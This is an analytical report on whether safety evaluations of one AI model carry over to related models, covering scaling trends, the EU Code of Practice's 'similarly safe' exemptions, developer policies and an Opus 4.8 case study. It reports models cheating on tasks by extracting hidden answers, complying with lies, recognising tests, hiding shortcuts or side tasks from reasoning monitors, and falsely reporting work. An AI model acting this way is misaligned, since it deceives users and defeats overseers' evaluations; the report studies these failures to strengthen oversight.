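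The version number suggested a small step from GPT-6 Astra, and an argument from similarity would have supported the release. OpenAI found the regressions only because it tested the new model itself. The case also shows that a gain in capability can make a propensity more harmful, because a model that stops halfway through a task has less opportunity to exceed its instructions than one that finishes.

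### Honesty in Claude Mythos 5.1

Even a single propensity, such as honesty, can improve in some ways and worsen in others. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have finished a task, or to invent the contents of a file or other input. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) tells it to lie, it complies more often if it thinks the lie would do little harm.

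Whether Mythos 5.1 is more honest than its predecessor therefore depends on what it is used for. A programmer who leaves it to work overnight mainly needs truthful reports of what it has done. A customer talking to a company's chatbot is at more risk from a model that will repeat the company's false claims. An old result about "honesty" can't be applied to either case unless the evaluator says which kind of honesty the test measured.

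The comparison also depends on the choice of earlier model. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who can choose the earlier model could therefore describe Mythos 5.1 as either an improvement or a regression.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. This new information applied to models in general, including ones Anthropic had already released.

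Results can sometimes carry over from a stronger model to a weaker one. If evaluators have shown that the stronger model cannot do something dangerous, that is good reason to think the weaker one can't either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, because Anthropic already had stronger models. But Anthropic judged Sonnet 5's alignment risk to be higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. A model that is less capable than an assessed one is not necessarily better behaved. The same issue arises when comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview.

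### The case for prediction

The evidence so far is mostly against transfer, but it is biased because people write about surprises. Most test results probably change very little for most new checkpoints. A more systematic argument that we can learn about later models from earlier ones is that AI performance follows trends.

The best-established trends are scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of weights and the data and computing power used to train it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth.

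This is stronger than ordinary resemblance because the prediction comes from a relationship measured across many models and doesn't assume that the new model is like any one of them. In Davies and Russell's terms, researchers have estimated part of a determination rule, in which computing power is one of the features that determine the loss.

The same report also shows that a trend across earlier models can fail to predict how the next one will perform. On a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a decision by what was known at the time, earlier models had got worse as they got bigger. Extrapolating from them would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it scored almost perfectly.

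Trends in dangerous capabilities have been less reliable than trends in loss. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth per year. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

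AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore looked stable just before it failed to predict the next two models. This kind of check measures how well the past data agree, but not the risk that the next model will break the pattern. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

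Long tasks are particularly hard to predict, for a simple mathematical reason. If an attack has n steps and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A steady improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden leap from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised Zero Energy and its successors always did. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind and disappear with a smoother measure.

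Evaluators should therefore record partial progress. If they know only that a model has never finished a 20-step attack, they cannot tell whether its chance of success at each step is 80% or 50%. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, would show how much a successor would need to improve to finish the attack.

Propensities have no comparable laws. Loss falls predictably with more computing power because developers train models to reduce it. How often a model deceives its users depends on the developer's choices, such as which behaviours to reward, and these can change between versions. The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra happened while the model was improving at its tasks, and no trend in computing power would have predicted it.

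Prediction is most useful for deciding what to test. Before testing a new model, a developer can write down the scores it expects, with a range of error based on its own past predictions. If the results fall inside the range, the old evidence still has some value. A result outside the range is a sign that the new model differs in some way the developer has not understood, and the developer should then extend its testing to areas where it had planned to rely on the old results.

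### When equal scores mean different things

All these comparisons assume that a score means the same thing for both models, and this can fail in several ways.

The simplest reason a test can miss a difference between two models is that both score close to the maximum. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its recent models did almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, and that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. Two models that both score 99% on such a test may behave very differently on harder requests. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest hacking tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could not measure how much better a successor was.

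A combined score can also hide a change. Anthropic's system card describes a test of factual questions in which the model may decline to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Suppose the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. A hypothetical model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 40 refusals scores 40. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 refusals also scores 40, although it gives twice as many wrong answers.

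Models can also earn the same score by different means. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20, an evaluator could report a success rate of 70% if it counts the cheating as success, 50% if it counts it as failure, or 62.5% if it excludes those tasks. An honest model that solved 70 tasks would also score 70%, though the two models have different capabilities and very different propensities.

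Test recognition is more serious, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that somebody might be testing it. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that awareness, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test.

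Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at rate d. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of (1 − r)d.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised (r) | 10% | 70% |
| True rate of misbehaviour in use (d) | 2% | 6% |
| Measured rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Suppose an older model and its successor get identical scores on a safety test, but the successor misbehaves three times as often in real use. More capable models should generally be better at recognizing tests, so a comparison with an older model will tend to make the new one look safer than it is.

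Evaluators often check for this by reading a model's written reasoning, as Schoen and colleagues did. That works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can change that too. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose it takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tasks both before and after this training, but mentions 25 of them before and only 5 after. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model had become much better behaved.

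The developer would notice only if it had another way to detect the shortcuts. An outside evaluator might not know about the mistake, since the finished model's reasoning would show no sign of it.

A model may also become better at controlling its reasoning without such an accident. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Innocent-looking reasoning from Mythos 5.1 would therefore be weaker evidence of innocence than the same amount from an older model. To compare the two, a reviewer needs to know how the developer trained each model's reasoning, and needs a test of behaviour that doesn't rely on reading that reasoning.

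## Rules for treating a new AI model as similar to an assessed one

Developers release so many models and updates that few could put every one through a full assessment. Some regulators and companies have therefore written rules for when an earlier assessment is enough. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed ones, in Appendix 2 of its chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code was published on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

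The chapter covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a developer can show that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, some of its duties no longer apply. It must show this separately for each risk, so a model might count as similar for biological attacks but not for cyberattacks.

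### What can serve as a safe reference model

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. *Assessment.* Either the model was on the market before the Code came out, or its developer has completed the full process of assessing and reducing its systemic risks, judged them acceptable, and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.
2. *Visibility.* The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and "affordances", such as the tools it can use.
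3. *No contrary evidence.* There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The last condition is stricter than the 510(k) rule for medical devices, which allows a device to be a predicate even after a serious recall.

A developer automatically meets the visibility condition for its own models. It also meets the condition for another company's model if it has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. If it has less information, it has to show that what it knows is enough, and allow for what it doesn't know. But developers don't always know their own products well. AECL, for example, was ignorant of the old routines in the Therac-25.

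### The three tests for a similarly safe model

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

1. *Risk scenarios.* After identifying the systemic risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. *Benchmarks.* The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
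3. *Differences.* The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

The benchmark test is an a fortiori argument, like the result model of precedent, because one higher score can defeat the comparison. The test about differences resembles the differences premise in the scheme for safety claims, but it is weaker. The scheme requires a search for differences, whereas the Code requires only that the developer *knows* of no dangerous difference, which is easier to meet if the developer has barely looked.

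The test about risk scenarios partly makes up for this. When identifying risks, the developer must consider what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. A reported failure in a similar model is therefore hard to ignore, but a change that has not yet caused an incident can still go unnoticed.

### Two versions of the wording

The wording of the benchmark and differences tests differs between the PDF of the Code and the web copy, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The PDF requires only that the benchmarks be "relevant", while the web copy requires them to measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the systemic risk. The PDF's differences test mentions architecture and affordances, which the web copy leaves out.

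The Future of Life Institute links to the PDF as the official version, so the PDF's wording should prevail. METR's August 2025 example framework for developers also includes architecture in its paraphrase.

The choice of wording affects what a developer has to test. Under the PDF's wording, a benchmark of how often a model deceives people could be "relevant", with a lower score being better, while the web copy limits the comparison to capabilities. But a developer relying on the PDF could also decide that a general benchmark is relevant and a biology benchmark is not, which the web copy would not allow. A careful developer would run both kinds of capability benchmark, as well as propensity benchmarks.

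### How much higher a score can be

If developers read "negligible margin of error" as ordinary statistical error, they could treat models with large differences in score as similar. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 100 questions drawn at random. Their scores will often differ by several points, and a gap of up to about 14 points is within the usual 95% range. A new model that scored 62% against the reference's 50% would then pass. With 10,000 questions, the range shrinks to about 1.4 points. Smaller benchmarks would therefore allow larger differences, so "negligible" has to mean that the margin itself is small.

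Requiring *all* the scores to pass gives a developer a reason to run as few benchmarks as it can justify, and the Code sets no minimum. Suppose the two models are equally capable, but each benchmark has a 5% chance of wrongly making the new one look better, and so failing it. If the errors are independent, the new model has a 60% chance of passing ten benchmarks (0.95¹⁰) and an 86% chance of passing three.

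The developer must also allow for measurement errors and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figure, but a safety margin only makes sense if uncertainty counts against the developer, as it does in a non-inferiority trial. If the reference model scores 50% and the difference between the models is uncertain by four points, the new model should score no more than 46%.

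### Which duties fall away

A model that qualifies is exempt from four duties in the Code:

- *Independent evaluation.* The developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test the model for that risk.
- *Access after release.* It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, to its written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- *Six-monthly updates.* Developers normally update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt if it qualifies for every systemic risk identified.
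- *Publication.* The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The developer still has to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it thinks the reference model and the new model meet the conditions. It must also report serious incidents and reassess the model if its capabilities, propensities or uses change materially.

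Dropping the independent evaluation is the most worrying of these exemptions. The comparison fails if somebody knows of a dangerous difference, and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to find one. Without them or a published summary, the AI Office may be the only outsider able to question the comparison. The Office may also see the argument for similarity late, because a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report without it and the full report up to 15 business days later.

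### When the reference loses its status

If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer knows which models relied on the reference because it had to justify each comparison. This is better than the 510(k) procedure, where Zargar and Carr had to reconstruct by hand which devices descended from recalled ones.

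The six months apply when the new model has lost its supporting evidence but nobody has found anything wrong with it. That would be far too long to leave a dangerous model on sale, and other parts of the Code require faster action if the developer finds that the new model's own risks are unacceptable. The developer must then restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

Replacing the reference model can also hide a fault that the new model shares with the old reference. Suppose the old reference loses its status because a jailbreak defeats its safeguards, and the new model has the same safeguards. Comparing the new model to a second reference with similar benchmark scores would not make it any safer. The developer should have to test the new model against that jailbreak before naming a replacement reference.

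### Whether an excused model can become a reference

Suppose model A has had a full assessment, and model B skips the independent evaluation because it qualifies by comparison with A. The developer may then compare model C with B only if B counts as having "completed" the full process.

The developer could argue that B has met every requirement, since outside evaluation is compulsory *unless* a model is similarly safe. On this reading, the developer could go on to compare D with C, and so on. If each model gains one point on a benchmark and each gain counts as minor, the tenth model after A scores ten points higher than A, even though no outside evaluator has tested a model since A.

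The text better supports the stricter reading, under which C has to be compared with A, or B has to go through the parts of the process it skipped. When a reference loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, so a model that skipped those parts has not completed the process. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

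The AI Office should say explicitly that only the stricter reading is acceptable. The looser reading would also slow down the response to a bad reference. If model A lost its status as a reference, the developer would have six months to deal with model B, and might claim another six months for model C once B lost its status too.

### Models marketed before the Code

The Code accepts models that were already on sale as points of comparison, much as Congress made existing medical devices the first predicates in 1976. Such a model doesn't need to have been assessed under the Code, as long as the developer has sufficient information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that few people have examined can meet this condition more easily than one in which evaluators have found faults.

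The damage is limited for capabilities. The chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. A new model that scores no higher than these is far behind the frontier in December 2026, and people have had well over a year to learn what models of that ability can do.

Capability benchmarks provide no such limit on propensities. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was on the market in April 2025, so it meets the first condition. OpenAI withdrew it, and its known faults are good grounds for rejecting it as a reference for harmful manipulation, but it would have qualified if nobody had noticed the flattery. A developer should also have to name the exact version it uses as a reference, because other versions of GPT-4o behaved better.

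In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the chairs recommend reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. The first review would be a good time to require a full assessment of any older model a developer still wants to use as a reference.

### Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment

Company policies usually approach the question from the other side, by stating when a new model needs its own assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, required one when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two things made it so:

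- It showed at least a fourfold increase in *effective compute* on tests related to the risks. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better ways of using the model had accumulated.

The six-month rule was crude, but it didn't rely on measuring how much the model had changed. Finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples produced emergent misalignment, and that amount of training is far below a fourfold increase in compute.

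The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a new analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" than all the models Anthropic has already analysed. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic adds that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so not every release would need its own.

If the company published its measurements, an outsider could check a fourfold increase more easily than a "significant" one. But the figure was more precise than the science could support. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict a related quantity, the sixfold buffer in scale mentioned in its first policy. The new wording allows for better judgement, but a company eager to release a model also has a reason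 to call an improvement insignificant, as Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as an addition to an older system.

### The comparison set

How far models can drift from an assessed one before a rule requires a new assessment depends on which model each release is compared with. Suppose each release scores two points higher than the last on a test of hacking, and a model needs a full assessment if it scores more than three points above the model it is compared with. Comparing each release with the one before would never trigger a full assessment, while comparing it with the last fully assessed model would trigger one every second release.

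| Comparator | Which of ten releases need a full assessment |
|---|---|
| The previous release | None |
| The last fully assessed model | 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th |
| The original model | 2nd to 10th |

If each release is compared with the previous one, the score rises by 20 points without any release triggering an assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by comparing each release with the last fully assessed model. Under version 3.4, the result depends on what counts as an analysis. If a brief discussion of each small release counts, every release joins the comparison set, and small changes can add up without limit. If only a thorough analysis counts, the rule works much like the one in version 2.2.

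Some rules compare each new model to a fixed standard, which is one of the remedies for drift. Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". A METR template allows lighter checks for models that score substantially below the frontier models of early 2024. As models improve, more of them exceed these standards and need the report or the fuller checks.

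Other comparators change for reasons outside the developer's control. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Each time another company publishes better weights, more models become exempt. The exemption is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free, but it doesn't show that the exempt model is safe.

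Comparing a new model with a large set of assessed models can also miss a new combination of capabilities. Suppose one assessed model is excellent at biology but poor at working alone, and another is the reverse. A new model could match the first at biology and the second at working alone. It wouldn't surpass the better model at either skill, but it might be the first that could carry out a long biology project by itself. The comparison for the ASR XL hip implant had the same weakness because it used a different predicate for each of three characteristics. Under the Code, a developer could use a different reference for each systemic risk, though it must still judge the overall risk acceptable.

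### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release, major changes in how people could use an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Somebody has to test an update or watch it in use to notice an unexpected gain, so this last condition can't justify skipping the tests.

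In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like Anthropic, it then moved from numerical thresholds towards judgement. The September 2025 framework called for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

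California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not set a threshold for "substantially", but the largest developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Outsiders can then check whether a company follows its own criterion, even if the criterion is weak.

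The companies' triggers depend mainly on gains in capability. A model that became less honest without becoming more capable might not meet any of them. California's term "substantially modified" could cover such a model, and the Code's trigger for reassessment explicitly includes material changes in propensities.

A developer still has to find out whether a propensity has changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools or using it for important internal work. Testing after each phase would cover the late changes that OpenAI called incremental when it released o1.

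METR's example framework also shows how a standard can change. The August 2025 version placed a model in a high-risk tier for AI research if it succeeded half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. The November version raised this to 40 hours (METR, 2025), so a model that could manage projects of only up to 20 hours would no longer be in the tier. The revision also required stronger security at the new threshold, and METR does not present the framework as its own view of what is ideal. But a developer that made such a change should explain what evidence justified it.

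### Smaller siblings of an assessed model

These rules are best suited to families of models. Developers often release a large model together with smaller, cheaper ones trained in much the same way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "relative capability assessments" for such cases. For example, an evaluator might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe enough to release.

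Fully assessing each sibling would take a lot of work. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, and the developer may also need to find and brief outside evaluators. The same experts could spend those weeks on the next large model, where they are more likely to find something new. The number of models to assess may also grow quickly. The chairs wrote the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that the law's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

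The argument works well if the large model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, since a weaker sibling probably can't either. It works less well if the large model is safe because of its safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the large model could usefully answer 90% of dangerous requests and its safeguards let through one in 1,000, so it helps with 0.9 requests per 1,000. A smaller sibling could usefully answer only 60%, but its cheaper safeguards let through 20 in 1,000, so it helps with 12. The smaller model therefore helps with about 13 times as many dangerous requests, although it scores lower on every capability benchmark. The developer has to compare the safeguards directly.

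### Propensities that light benchmarks miss

A model can behave worse than a related one even when their safeguards are identical, as Anthropic's higher estimate of alignment risk for Claude Sonnet 5 suggests. Under the Code, such a difference prevents the developer from treating the models as similar only if the developer knows about it, and quick tests of knowledge or coding would not reveal it.

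*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a European Commission collection, proposes two kinds of trigger, one for capabilities and one based on safety benchmarks. This would help, but the study describes safety benchmarks as still in development. A model that recognises tests could also pass them while behaving worse in use.

The exemption is therefore easiest to defend for weapons and cyberattacks, where a lack of ability can rule out the harm, and hardest for loss of control and manipulation, where much depends on what the model tends to do. For those last two risks, a developer should have to test the new model's propensities before claiming the exemption. The AI Office could also send a random sample of "similarly safe" models to outside evaluators. If they found dangerous differences that developers had missed, the office would have evidence for narrowing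 the exemption. The chance of being sampled would also give developers a reason to check more carefully.

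## A worked case: Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to the public in May 2026. It had already assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had shared only with selected organisations since April. Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In the system card for Opus 4.8, it argued that the new model did not add significantly to catastrophic risk, largely because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview. Outsiders can check much of this argument because Anthropic published both models' scores, including those that count against its conclusion.

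### The argument for each kind of risk

For novel chemical and biological weapons, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with experts, trials and automated tests, and found that it did not cross the company's threshold for help with such weapons.
2. Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in the ways that matter for these weapons.
3. So Opus 4.8 does not cross the threshold either.

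For weapons that already exist, Anthropic accepted that Opus 4.8 might significantly help people with basic technical training. It relied on classifiers and access controls to stop them, rather than arguing that the model lacked the ability to help.

The third risk is that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers. On an index of general capability, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Anthropic concluded that both findings "carry over directly" to Opus 4.8.

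The finding about pace describes how fast research was moving up to April, rather than any particular model. That pace could change in May if staff found better ways to use Mythos Preview. Adding Opus 4.8 could not have changed Anthropic's measure of acceleration, because the measure counts only models that were the most capable when they were released.

New evidence supported the finding about researchers. Anthropic collected failures from about 5,600 sessions in which its staff used Opus 4.8. In one session, the model repeatedly told a user that it was watching some code changes for errors when it was not. Evidence like this comes from Opus 4.8 itself, so it does not depend on whether the model resembles Mythos Preview.

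Anthropic's argument about misalignment rested on two claims, that Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview and that new tests showed Opus 4.8 generally behaved better than Opus 4.7. Anthropic needed both because a less capable model could be more dangerous than a more capable one if it were more misaligned.

### What Anthropic skipped

Anthropic ran only automated tests to assess weapons risk for Opus 4.8. It skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. It also treated chemical risk as "bounded" by what experts had found when testing Mythos Preview. Its reasons were that Opus 4.8 was not more capable overall on the biological tests, and that it scored 86.2% on an organic chemistry test where Mythos Preview scored 86.5%.

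The skipped tests were the ones that had revealed why Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold. In the card for that model, Anthropic attributed this to weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Experts who worked with the model found that it preferred over-complicated plans and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. Automated tests mostly measure knowledge and well-defined work, and Mythos Preview was strong at both, so a lower score on them does not show that Opus 4.8 has the weaknesses that kept Mythos Preview below the threshold.

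One automated test, a prediction task from gene therapy, offers some evidence about judgment. Models could train their own tool on public data, some of it misleading. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 without the data and between 0.746 and 0.783 with it, while Mythos Preview scored above 0.82 in both cases. This suggests that Opus 4.8 has poorer judgment than Mythos Preview, but a single task is a poor substitute for a panel of experts.

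### The scores

The main tests of knowledge about existing biological threats favoured Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| First long task | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long task | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Both models scored far above the human expert average of 0.221 on the virology questions. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on the long tasks as notable, and on the first of these tasks one model scored above 0.80 and the other below.

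Anthropic also compared the models on nine general life-science tests. Opus 4.8 won one, tied one and lost seven. Three of the losses were by half a percentage point or less, so a second run might reverse them. The win was by a much larger margin. Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% and Mythos Preview scored 29.6% on problems human experts had been unable to solve. This test is arguably the closest of the nine to the scientific reasoning that Mythos Preview lacked. Counting wins and losses gives this win the same weight as a loss by 0.3 points, and Anthropic gave no reason for discounting it.

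### The two biological-risk tests that Opus 4.8 won

Anthropic did explain why it discounted two better results on its biological-risk tests.

The first test measures whether a model can evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. An automated grader judged that Opus 4.8 had done so for seven of ten targets and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that it does not use this test to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and that it already applies safeguards against help with known weapons.

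This may well be right, but Anthropic gave no corrected score. In April, it had reported the same poor result as a weaker performance than two older models, without blaming the grader. People look harder for a fault in a test when they dislike the result, so it would have helped if someone had regraded both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

In the second test, a model receives measurements for some RNA sequences and must rank others by how well they will work. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the true ranking. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic pointed out that scientists would make only the most promising sequences, so their order matters most. Among the top 5%, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

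That distinction is sensible, since a football scout who can tell poor players from average ones but can't rank the best is little use to a top club. But Anthropic added the measure for this card, apparently because Opus 4.8 had won on the old one, and a company can usually find a measure that favors the model it prefers. Here, an older measure does support the explanation, because Mythos Preview also designed the better sequences, with a top score of 11.22 against 10.06 for Opus 4.8.

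A strict a fortiori argument, like the result model of precedent, fails if the target is worse on any relevant dimension. Opus 4.8 is worse on at least one, so the argument fails for it. Anthropic kept the comparison by setting one test aside and changing how it interpreted another. Both were judgments by the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic was open about this and called its conclusion "uncertain". It also mentioned preliminary results from new tests that made it somewhat more confident. If published, those results would be stronger evidence than the comparison, because they measure Opus 4.8 directly.

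*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the comparison works only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in any relevant respect. The strict argument does require this. But if Mythos Preview is far below the threshold, a model that is slightly better in one respect will probably be below it too.

### How sure the finding on Mythos Preview was

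Anthropic said its overall assessment of Mythos Preview involved "judgment calls" because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the objective tests. The human studies were therefore especially important.

More than a dozen experts rated how much Mythos Preview would help somebody plan a catastrophe, from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. If a third of the experts had given it a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign that the model might cross the threshold. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance that none of 12 would do so is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. On this measure, Mythos Preview was some way below the threshold.

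The evidence on chemical weapons is much weaker, because only two chemical experts took part. By the same reasoning, two experts would both fail to give a 4 about 44% of the time. Anthropic used the finding from these two experts as a bound on the chemical risk of Opus 4.8.

The uplift trials were small, but the result of one was far from the level Anthropic would have considered notable. Anthropic asked biologists to write a difficult laboratory protocol. The 12 who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and the ten who used an older model, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. An average below 1.8 would have been notable. In another trial, with ten participants, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

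The people in these studies used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, not the final model. Anthropic judged the two comparable based on automated tests and its knowledge of the changes. So applying the finding to the final Mythos Preview already relied on an argument from similarity, before anyone compared it with Opus 4.8.

### Restricted access and general release

Anyone could use Opus 4.8, whereas few people could use Mythos Preview. This difference does not invalidate the comparison for novel weapons, because Anthropic had said its finding about Mythos Preview would hold "even if we were to release the model for general availability".

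For known weapons, safety depends on safeguards, so the number of users matters a great deal. Suppose, hypothetically, that one dangerous request in 100,000 gets past the classifiers. If vetted users send 10,000 such requests, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through, whereas about 100 would get through if the public sent ten million.

For misalignment, Anthropic added two ways a widely used model could do harm. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic thought both unlikely, mainly because its tests had found no consistent harmful goals. It also argued that governments adopt new technology cautiously and that its terms of service forbid other developers from using the model for such research. But customers can break those terms, and Anthropic conceded that it can monitor outside use much less well than its own. Its tests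 of whether the model would behave differently in these settings were "very lightweight".

To judge these two risks, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, its most capable public model until then. The full argument therefore relies on two source models, Mythos Preview for capability and Opus 4.7 for public use. As with the ASR XL hip implant, neither source had the new version's combination of properties, which here is more capability than Opus 4.7 and wider access than Mythos Preview. The small capability gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 limits how much this weakens the argument, but a larger gap would have made it a serious weakness.

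In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a generally favourable review, thezvi warned of "double counting", where a company could withhold one model because it is too dangerous, then excuse another from precautions because it is less dangerous than the first. Thezvi thought Anthropic had not done this here, because it had judged Mythos Preview acceptable except for its hacking ability.

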